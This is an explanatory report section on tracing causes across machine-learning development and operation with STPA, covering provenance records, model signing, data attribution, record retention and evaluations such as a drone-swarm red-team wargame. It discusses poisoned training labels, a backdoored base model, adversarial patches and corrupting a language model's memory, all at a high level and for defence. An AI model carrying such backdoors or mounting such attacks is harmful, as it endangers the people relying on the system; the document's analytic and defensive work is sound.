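An analyst can write out the chain of causes from the missed pedestrian back to the changed labels without opening a data file. But after the accident on day 210, the company also has to find out which weights that car was running, which photographs trained them, and which other cars have the same flaw. This information is available only if engineers recorded it as they worked, and hazard analysts seldom see those records.

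The company therefore needs two traces. The *analysis trace* links losses, hazards, UCAs, scenarios and constraints by identifier, so that SC-5 leads to UCA-5, then to H-1 and L-1. It describes kinds of event, such as a data engineer admitting a batch with wrong labels. The *artefact trace* links a particular batch to the dataset version that includes it, the training run, the weights, the release and the cars. It consists of *provenance records*, which are evidence of where an artefact came from and who did what to it.

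From the analysis trace, the company knows that a bad batch could reach a car, what hazard it could create and who could have stopped it. The company also needs the artefact trace to find out whether a bad batch did reach a car and to list the cars whose weights depend on that batch.

### The shared key

The traces connect wherever a loss scenario includes an artefact version, such as weights version 7 in LS-1. A version number alone does not reliably identify a file, because someone can save a different file under the same number. A *digest*, a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, is safer because changing even one label in the file produces a different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest under SHA-256, the usual method.

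A minimal set of records for the invented case might look like this. Each file's row would also hold its digest.

| Record | What it is | Made from | Action, controller and day | Scenario that names it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 | Bought-in batch, 10,000 photographs | Supplier's delivery | Admit, data engineer, day 0 | LS-5 |
| A-2 | Dataset version 4, 100,000 photographs | A-1 and nine other batches | Close dataset, data engineer, day 10 | LS-3, LS-4 |
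| A-5 | Published base model | Unknown | Download, training engineer, day 18 | LS-9 |
| Run 7 | Training run | 90,000 photographs from A-2, and A-5 | Start training, training engineer, day 20 | None |
| A-3 | Weights version 7 | Run 7 | Output of Run 7 | LS-1 |
| A-4 | Test report | A-3 and the other 10,000 photographs from A-2 | Approve, evaluation lead, day 35 | LS-2 |
| Release 7 | Permission to install A-3 | A-3 and A-4 | Release, release manager, day 60 | None |
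| Car 0412 | A car in use | Release 7 | Install, car maker, day 75 | None |

LS-9 is the scenario behind UCA-9, in which the training engineer starts from a base model with a backdoor. The last column is the shared key. The third column should never be blank. If nobody could find the answer, the entry should be "unknown", because a later investigator might take a blank to mean that nobody asked.

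### Backward from an incident

The accident report gives the investigator a car and a date.

1. Look up the weights that car 0412 was running on day 210. The record gives A-3. The date matters because the car may receive an update before anyone examines it.
2. Look up what went into A-3, then what went into those inputs, and continue to the end. This produces ten batches and one base model.
3. Compare the digest of the files that Run 7 used with the digest of A-2. If they differ, someone changed the files between day 10 and day 20, and UCA-8 (training on files that nobody admitted) becomes the first thing to investigate.
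4. Read the scenarios that name the candidates. LS-5 directs the investigator to wrong labels and LS-9 to a backdoor in the base model.
5. Search the batches for whatever was unusual about the incident, in this case the jacket.

Looking through all 100,000 photographs at two seconds each would take a person about 56 hours. An image-search program that starts from the car's own picture of the pedestrian would be much quicker. Either search would find 50 photographs of the jacket, all in A-1 and all labeled "background".

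### Forward from a bad batch

The company can now search in the other direction and list everything made from A-1. Suppose it has 100,000 cars on the road. Of these, 70,000 run weights version 7, 20,000 run version 8 and 10,000 still run version 6. The company trained version 8 on dataset version 5, which also includes A-1, and version 6 on dataset version 3, which is older than A-1.

Write $D(b)$ for everything made from batch $b$, directly or through other records, and $w(u,t)$ for the weights in car $u$ on day $t$. The affected cars are then

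$$\{\,u : w(u,t) \in D(b)\,\}$$

There are 90,000 of them for A-1. The search also helps the release manager decide whether to roll back, because version 6 did not learn from A-1. The analysis trace shows that cruise control also uses weights version 7 (UCA-7), so the recall notice should tell drivers to leave it off.

A missing link does more harm in the forward search than in the backward one. In the backward search, investigators who miss a candidate batch and find nothing wrong with the others will probably keep looking. If they miss a version of the weights in the forward search, the company will tell the owners of cars running that version that their cars are safe. An artefact with an "unknown" input should therefore count as possibly affected until someone rules it out. A date might be enough to rule out the base model, since a model published before the supplier took its photographs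 can't have learned from them.

### Software for the analysis trace

A spreadsheet can hold a small analysis, but the links between entries are easy to break. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* represents every loss, hazard, UCA and scenario as a Python object with explicit references to the entries it depends on. Engineers can keep the analysis under version control with the product's code and attach an STPA responsibility to the software component that must fulfil it.

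The framework can also use a language model to judge whether one entry should link to another. In a test on 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the Leveson and Thomas handbook, the model found every link in the handbook and proposed others. For a radiation therapy machine, half of the links it proposed were not in the handbook. At least one of these seems to be a real omission from the handbook, which does not link a non-patient's unnecessary exposure to radiation with physical injury. Links between hazards and losses are probably the easiest to judge, so the test provides little evidence about longer chains.

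*Tool Support for System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2022) describes PASTA, a free extension for a code editor. It warns the analyst about entries that no other entry refers to and about control actions without a UCA. These warnings can reveal missing links but not incorrect ones. PASTA also draws the links as a diagram. Petzold and von Hanxleden used it to recreate a robotic lifeguard analysis with about 100 UCAs. The full diagram was too crowded to give an overview, but filtering by control action could reduce it to a couple of UCAs and their hazards, losses and constraints.

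Neither tool, as its developers describe it, has an entry type for a dataset or a set of weights. MIT's *STAMP Tools*, a list of software that MIT has not assessed, includes safeTbox, which can link any elements of a model and so might also hold artefacts. A text field for the digest in each scenario would also be enough. For the links between phases, the Eclipse Foundation's *RAFIA STPA glossary* usefully includes unsafe data that may result from another UCA as a category of cause. LS-4 fits this category well because the training engineer relied on a status that the data engineer should not have given.

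### Build records, signatures and bills of materials

Engineers can borrow from software security for the artefact trace. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering while people write, build and distribute it. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, has one set of levels for source code and another for builds (SLSA, 2025). Two more sets, for build environments and dependencies, were still in development.

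A build record in SLSA's format lists what a build produced and what went into it. A training run fits the format fairly well.

| Field in the build record | Entry for weights version 7 |
|---|---|
| Subject | Digest of A-3 |
| Resolved dependencies | Digests of A-2, A-5 and the training code |
| External parameters | Settings that the training engineer chose |
| Builder | The company's training computers |
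| Start and finish times | From day 20 |
| By-products | The training log, for use after an incident |

The list of dependencies is the weak point in a forward search because it may be incomplete. Even at Build Level 3, currently the highest, SLSA requires only "best effort" completeness. A version of the weights may therefore have been trained on A-1 even if its list omits A-1.

The record's outer format comes from in-toto, a project that defines how to write machine-checkable statements about software artefacts. The build record is one type of statement, and *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes another for training. The training statement would cover the dataset versions and their digests, the data sampling method, the code, the settings, the hardware and a checksum of the training log. A digital signature would bind all of this to the digest of the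 resulting model.

Tan and colleagues would put claims about the release into a *bill of materials*, a list of a product's ingredients, using the machine-learning version of the CycloneDX 1.6 format. A program would check these claims before an artefact entered training or deployment, then allow, quarantine or block it. The researchers have not yet tested the design. They would store the random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, only as hashes, which could hinder an investigation. Engineers could use a hash to confirm a seed that someone supplies, but they would need the seed itself to repeat the run.

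Signing a finished model is simpler, and some companies already do it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in which the publisher lists the digest of every file, which may include weights, configuration and datasets, and signs the whole list once. NVIDIA signs the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue this way. In June 2025, adding details of the training data to the format was still a plan. Google (2025) also hoped to extend signing to datasets and then use it to build tamper-proof records, which could automate much of the response to a compromised model.

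Adoption seems patchy. According to the summary of a talk on 6 October 2026 at an OpenSSF (2026) event, AI models fall entirely outside SLSA, in-toto and software bills of materials. That claim is too broad, given the formats above, but the gaps the summary lists are plausible: scattered lineage records, training environments that nobody can verify, unsigned models, and pipeline histories that someone could alter unnoticed. *Atlas* (2025) presents a prototype that addresses the gaps in training environments and pipeline histories with trusted hardware and transparency logs, which make later changes to a record detectable.

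### What a valid record establishes

Someone changed the 50 labels before delivery, so if the supplier signs A-1 on delivery, the signature will still be valid. The signatures on the tampered Orion updates were valid too. Tan and colleagues warn that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor.

| Record | What a valid one establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Link in the STPA analysis | An analyst saw how one entry could lead to another | Whether it has happened |
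| Digest | The file matches the one that someone recorded | Who made the file, and from what |
| Signature | The holder of the key signed this file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the file was sound when the holder signed it |
| Signed build record | The training platform reported these inputs | Inputs missing from the list, and whether the platform was itself secure |
| Bill of materials | The publisher claims these ingredients | Whether the claim is complete and true |

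Signatures are still useful to an investigator. If A-1's signature is valid and the labels are wrong, the error was already there when the supplier signed the batch. The company can then stop looking for an intruder on its own storage server, at least for those 50 photographs.

### From use to cause

The artefact trace can establish that A-1 went into weights version 7, but so did the other nine batches. To find out whether A-1 made the detector ignore the jacket, the company can retrain without it and show the new detector the image from the accident. Let $f(D)$ be the score for "pedestrian" that a detector trained on dataset $D$ gives that image. The effect of leaving out batch $b$ is

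$$\Delta(b) = f(D \setminus b) - f(D)$$

A large positive value means the batch was lowering the score. Training involves random choices, so one run of each kind is not enough. Five runs on the full dataset and five without each of the ten batches would total 55.

Leaving out one batch at a time can also miss the cause. If two batches each had enough wrong labels to create the flaw, it would remain after removing either one, and both would look harmless. The engineers would have to remove both together, and ten batches form 45 pairs to try.

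*Data attribution* methods estimate these effects without retraining for every batch. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report in *MAGIC* that, for large neural networks, earlier methods' estimates often correlate only weakly with the true effect. Their own method gives much closer estimates. It calculates how slightly increasing or decreasing each training example's contribution would have changed the result, following the effect through the whole training run. Engineers must be able to repeat that run to use the method, so they need the data order, settings and random seeds.

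*OLMoTrace* (2025) uses a simpler method for language models, finding passages in the training text that match the model's output word for word. A match can lead an investigator to a document, but it doesn't show that the document caused the output. When a car fails to detect a pedestrian, there is no text to match, so the car company would have to search for similar training images.

All these methods start from an example of the bad behaviour. Nobody at the company has one before day 210, so data attribution can't replace the label checks at admission. It also works only if the car kept the image.

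### How the trace decays

Retraining is the most common way to lose the trace. If engineers make version 8 by training version 7 further on new photographs, A-1 still affects the result even though it isn't in the new dataset. The record for version 8 has to list version 7 as an input, or a forward search from A-1 will miss version 8. The same applies if version 7 labelled the photographs for version 8. OpenSSF's *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* describes continuous training, in which new data automatically triggers retraining and redeployment. The pipeline then has to record the link itself, because no engineer is there to note it.

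Merging datasets hides the source of individual photographs. The data engineer can use a digest of dataset version 4 to check that nobody has changed it, but not to find which 10,000 photographs came from the supplier. A photograph's own digest also changes if the engineer crops or re-saves it. Storing a batch number with every photograph and keeping it through each merge is a practical remedy. Unpacking a compressed dataset also breaks a trace that relies on digests alone. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a group that sets provenance standards for digital media, addresses this by allowing the record for an uncompressed dataset to list the compressed file as an ingredient.

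Some datasets contain only web addresses. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, gives the example of LAION-400M, a large image collection, in *Development-time threats*. A site's owner can replace an image after the list is published without changing the list's hash. OWASP recommends hashing the individual entries, which would reveal the replacement, but an investigator would also need a saved copy to see the original image.

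A supplier may refuse to disclose anything about its staff or methods, and then the trace ends at A-1. The company can still keep the delivery exactly as it arrived and ask for a code number, rather than a name, for each labeller. If all 50 wrong labels have the same number, the company knows which other photographs to check first. If the supplier won't provide code numbers, buying the photographs in ten batches of 1,000 would narrow the search a little.

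### What to reopen after an update

When a model changes, parts of the analysis may no longer be true. Petzold and von Hanxleden planned a PASTA feature that would highlight the entries affected by a change, and Kiel University has offered it as a bachelor's thesis topic. With the shared key, a team can do much of this by hand, reopening each scenario that names the changed artefact or anything made from it, as well as the scenarios behind any approval that someone has to repeat.

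| Change | Scenarios to reopen | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A new batch goes into dataset version 5, and the company trains version 8 on it | LS-1 to LS-5 | Everything after the batch is new |
| The company retrains on dataset version 4 with new settings | LS-1, LS-2, LS-3 | The weights and test report are new, but the labels are the same |
| An engineer compresses version 7 | LS-1, LS-2, LS-3 | The old test report describes the uncompressed weights |
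| A second contractor relabels the test images | LS-2, LS-3 | The test report may change, but the weights do not |
| Cruise control starts to use version 7 | None by this rule | No file has changed, but the use has |

The last row is an exception because a new use changes no digest. The team therefore needs a separate rule: whenever another unit starts to rely on an artefact, analysts add that unit's UCAs and check whether the contexts in UCA-2 to UCA-5 still cover the new use, as they do when they merge chains.

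An update should add entries without overwriting the old ones. If an analyst changes "version 7" to "version 8" in LS-1, anyone who later investigates a car still running version 7 will find no scenario for that version. OWASP advises comparing the weights' checksum with the approved one before deployment and at every update. The same check could require that the new checksum already appears in at least one reviewed scenario.

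### How long to keep the records

The company needs to keep the record of a batch until the last car that depends on that batch leaves the road, and then long enough to complete an investigation. If it installs version 7 in new cars for three years and each car lasts 15 years, it needs to keep the record for more than 18 years.

The European Union's AI Act sets shorter periods for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. That documentation describes the training data, including its provenance and labelling, but need not include the data itself. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. These logs record events while the system is running, so they do not identify who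 admitted a particular batch of training data.

Neither period is binding yet. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed most of Chapter III of the Act, which contains both articles. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which the National Law Review says include those used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

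Even then, Articles 18 and 19 would probably not apply to the car company. The Act as adopted in 2024 leaves AI in cars largely to the rules for vehicle approval, which must eventually take account of some of the Act's requirements, but not those in Articles 18 and 19. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the amendment's full title, which mentions changes to the regulations on aviation and machinery but none to those on cars.

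The periods are still useful for comparison, since companies often treat a legal minimum as normal practice. If the car company kept its admission records for only six months, it would delete the entry for day 0 about four weeks before the accident on day 210. Ten years would be long enough for this accident, but not for one late in a car's life. If the company kept only the documentation, the investigator would have a description of a batch of 10,000 photographs but no way to look for the jacket.

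Privacy is a better reason than storage for deleting the dataset. At three megabytes each, 100,000 photographs take up 300 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. But the photographs show people in the street, and data protection law may limit how long the company can keep them. If it has to delete them, it can keep the digests, labels and batch numbers, which are enough to find the affected cars. Keeping copies with the faces blurred might preserve more, since the jackets would remain visible. Each copy would have a new digest, so it would need a link to the original's record.

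## What tests of these methods have shown

Nobody appears to have tested whether analysts can find a cross-phase chain, such as the one from the changed labels to the missed pedestrian, before it hurts someone. Researchers have tried STPA on systems with learned components and compared it with other techniques on systems without them, but nearly always within one phase.

### The drone-swarm wargame

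The best recent evidence on security comes from a wargame that Walsh and colleagues reported in March 2026. In the scenario, one person supervises a swarm of drones that watch the perimeter of a military base. The defending team, Blue, applied STPA-Sec to the system's control diagram and selected mitigations. The attacking team, Red, used a modified form of STPA-Sec in which it chose the losses it wanted to cause, worked out what any such system would have to do, and looked for unsafe control actions without knowing Blue's design. It prioritized attacks that would work against many designs.

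The teams named the same four losses, but Blue ranked loss of life first and Red ranked loss of sensitive information first. They found mostly the same hazards, though Blue missed the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable.

Red came up with 21 attacks. Twenty were relevant to Blue's system, Blue had not anticipated 11, and 10 succeeded at least partly. In one successful attack, Red created a distraction to draw the drones, which investigate anything ambiguous, away from the real intruders. Disguising the intruders as friendly troops failed because Blue had planned to mark its own troops with visual tags. For printed patches that hide a person from the vision model, the recorded outcome is that a practical test is needed. The other outcomes were probably also judged without practical tests.

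Using STPA-Sec, the Blue team anticipated 10 of the 21 attacks. Walsh and colleagues conclude that the method enables defenders to anticipate attacks, but no second Blue team worked without it, so the result can't show how much it helped.

The wargame did not test links across phases, since none of the 20 attacks listed in the slides acts on training data. The closest attack uses false alarms to corrupt a language model's memory while the system is running. The scoring could not have exposed this gap, because Red's attacks were the only measure of what Blue had missed, so Blue loses no points if both teams overlook the training data. A third team playing the supplier of the training images would be easy to add.

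### A trained drone in the wind

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to reinforcement learning. Its example is a simulated delivery drone flown by a single trained network. An analyst can't separate such a network into control loops, so the paper divides the flight into three phases (takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing) and plans separate tests for each.

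The researchers' published results cover obstacle avoidance. After 20 million training steps, the drone had to get past a tree to reach its target, and the researchers then added wind.

| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The drone succeeded in 90 per cent of flights with a cluster of three trees and no wind. The researchers attributed the failures mainly to one unsafe control action, in which the drone avoids the obstacle with the wrong amount of force.

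They judged the drone safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles did not vary in size. That seems generous, because even in still air the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which their analysis lists as a hazard. The still-air result also comes from only 20 flights, and 20 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

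The researchers next used the hazards to revise the drone's training. They decided that the drone had experienced too few disturbances, so they added 3 million training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They left the results for a later paper, so it is not yet known whether the changes worked.

This test comes closest to linking phases, since the researchers traced a failure in flight back to a decision about training. But all four of their UCAs for obstacle avoidance are the drone's, not the developer's. A cross-phase analyst would add one such as "the developer starts training without strong wind when the drone will have to fly in it." The flaw was also easy to activate, because testers know that wind varies and can simulate it. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss rare cases, and a backdoor triggered by a patterned jacket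 would be one.

### Comparisons with other techniques

An older experiment is more rigorous, though it did not involve machine learning. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each component can fail and the effects of each failure. The participants were 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used all three techniques, applying each to a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For each technique, the students had two hours of training and up to two hours to write software safety requirements.

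| Technique | Share of requirements found ("recall") | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA was the most effective technique but took the longest. Both differences were statistically significant, although there were only three group reports for each technique.

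The "recall" figures add up to 100 per cent, so they seem to measure each technique's share of one combined list of requirements, not how many of the real problems it found. A group could raise its score by writing more requirements, useful or not. The coverage of different types is better evidence, because repeating the same kind of requirement doesn't increase it. STPA also looks less slow when output is taken into account, as its groups produced about 0.38 per cent of the combined list per minute, compared with 0.35 per cent for FMEA and 0.26 per cent for fault trees.

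Later comparisons are more mixed. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, a paper on autonomous ships, summarizes several. Two studies of such ships concluded that STPA could cover the most important hazards. A study of mobile robots rated STPA above bow-tie analysis, which diagrams an accident's causes and consequences, but recommended using both. A study of automatic braking in cars applied STPA and three other methods and found advantages and disadvantages in all four. The summary mentions no test of links between development and operation. Qi and colleagues included development when they compared DeepSTPA with STPA, but they relied on their own ratings.

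The closest precedent for a proper test comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes workshops that taught STPA to 59 NRC staff. Randomly assigned groups of two to eight people analysed two real systems from the nuclear industry, not knowing that design flaws in both had led to adverse events. Every group found real flaws that the original designers and reviewers had overlooked.

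Those flaws were not planted, but the organizers knew about them and the analysts did not, as a fair test requires. The main weakness is that no other groups analysed the same systems with another method over the same period. The original designers are a poor comparison group because they had to design a whole system, while the workshop groups only had to look for problems. The published findings also focus on the real flaws and include little about false alarms. The exercises did not involve trained models, and nobody had to trace a flaw through a training pipeline.

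### Differences between analysts, and the cost in hours

At the NRC, groups of about four or more people gave the most consistent results. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues treat variation between analysts as normal for qualitative methods, which they argue are meant to make judgment open to audit, not to eliminate it. That's reasonable for one analysis, but a company choosing between two sets of constraints still needs to know how much the results depend on who did the analysis.

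In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues examined three systems-based methods, the family to which STPA belongs. The methods had weak to moderate stability and accuracy in predicting risks, with no statistically significant differences among them. The researchers call for more testing.

Disagreement could be worse for long chains. If two analysts agreed on each link 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other links, they would agree on an entire five-link chain only about 33 per cent of the time ($0.8^5$). Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent, but two teams could still agree on most individual UCAs and report quite different chains.

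Analysts also differ in how they handle a long list of scenarios. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, an STPA of a radiotherapy system, the analysts prioritized scenarios that related to the department's recent experience or seemed to lack safeguards, and they acknowledge that this was subjective. A dormant flaw would rank low on the first criterion because nobody has experienced it yet.

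Few studies report how many hours the analysis took. If all seven students worked throughout, the 116-minute average in Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment comes to about 13.5 person-hours for one small system. Learning the method takes longer. Thomas and colleagues mention an 80-hour training class, and Mylius estimates that someone already working in system safety could become familiar with STPA within a few weeks. The radiotherapy analysts warn of a "significant time investment". The wargame slides give neither hours nor team sizes. None of these figures includes the work of adding a development structure, which could be substantial because the number of chains grows quickly with each phase.

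### Language models as analysts

A language model can draft an analysis cheaply. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help analyse a hiking-trail recommendation app. Starting from 20 stakeholders and 145 losses, they obtained 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for under $2, then merged them into 50 with human supervision.

Fifty hazards is still far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some are not hazards in their sense, such as "System lacks a centralized dashboard", which describes a missing safeguard. But Hong and colleagues did include a development action, data scientists changing the version of the language model or its prompts. One resulting unsafe control action is upgrading the model without thorough analysis. Hong and colleagues present this link between phases as an illustration and do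 not test whether their analysis found the right links.

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of language model matters. Their tool prompts a model for the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates four slots for each control action, one for each type of unsafe control action (UCA), and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. On an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, models from five vendors averaged between 45 and 183 UCAs per system.

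For most combinations of model and system, the number of UCAs varied little when the researchers repeated the run with a different random seed. But a model can also repeat the same omission in each run. The slots guarantee completeness only for the control actions in the model's own diagram, so if the diagram has no data engineer, the code creates no slot for admitting a bad batch. In eight cases where one vendor's model gave a truncated answer, the tool recorded "not applicable" and kept a log. A reviewer who doesn't check the log could mistake those entries for the model's actual judgments.

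These tests of ordinary systems did not cover links across phases, but the work revealed a practical problem for anyone testing such links. An early version of the tool compared analyses by identifier and reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. Matching by shared words helped, but for most types of entry it still found 43 to 61 percentage points fewer matches than a comparison based on meaning.

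### The missing experiment

In a direct test, organizers would plant known flaws in a development pipeline and ask teams to find the causal chains from those flaws to losses. They could build a braking detector and run it in a simulated car, so nobody is at risk. They might plant eight flaws, including changed labels from a supplier, a careless labeller's mistakes, a backdoor in a base model, and a harmful fine-tune after the final evaluation.

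Before any team starts, the organizers should train the detector with and without each flaw and keep only the flaws that change how the car behaves. Otherwise, they would grade teams on tracing causal chains that don't exist. They should also plant some ordinary faults in the car to find out whether teams that spend time investigating development overlook problems in operation. A few decoys would be useful too, such as a supplier with a bad reputation but perfect labels.

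Every team should receive the same documents, training and hours. The experiment needs a third kind of team because the instruction to draw a development structure would itself show teams where to look.

| Team | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Operation only | Draw the control structure of the car in use |
| Reminder | The same, plus one sentence saying that causes may lie in development |
| Both structures | Draw development and operation, and join them at versioned artefacts |

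If the teams with the reminder did as well as those with both structures, a company could skip the extra diagrams.

The organizers then have to count the chains found, missed and falsely reported. A chain counts as found if the team names the right control action, the artefact that carries the flaw and the hazard in the car. Suppose eight flaws were planted and a team reports 20 chains, five of which match planted flaws. The team has missed three, but its other 15 chains are not necessarily false, because STPA is supposed to identify what could happen as well as what has happened. Graders have to run each of the 15 forwards through the pipeline to check whether it could occur. If nine could occur and six break at some link, the team has six false reports.

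Each team should submit only the 20 chains it considers most important, because a team could otherwise score well by listing every conceivable chain. The graders shouldn't know which instructions a team had, and they should match chains by meaning because Tetteh and colleagues had trouble with names.

Size is probably the main obstacle. If the scores of teams with the same instructions have a standard deviation of 1.5 chains, the organizers would need about ten teams of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of two chains. With four people in each team, that is 120 people, about twice as many as took part at the NRC. Two working days each would come to 1,920 person-hours, not counting the organizers' time.

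Part of the groundwork for a test exists, because researchers in the TrojAI programme already had models with known backdoors to work on. Their task, however, was to detect the flaws, not to trace them to somebody's decision. Language models could also replace human teams in a cheap first trial, which would help the organizers find unclear documents and scoring rules but would not show how well people perform.

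A single company could start with the kind of pilot that Mylius recommends, recording the hours spent and the number and severity of new loss scenarios. If it ran the analysis first without the development structure and then with it, it would learn how many hours the structure adds and which new scenarios it helps find. The company still could not tell how many chains its analysts missed, because nobody knows how many flaws a real pipeline contains.
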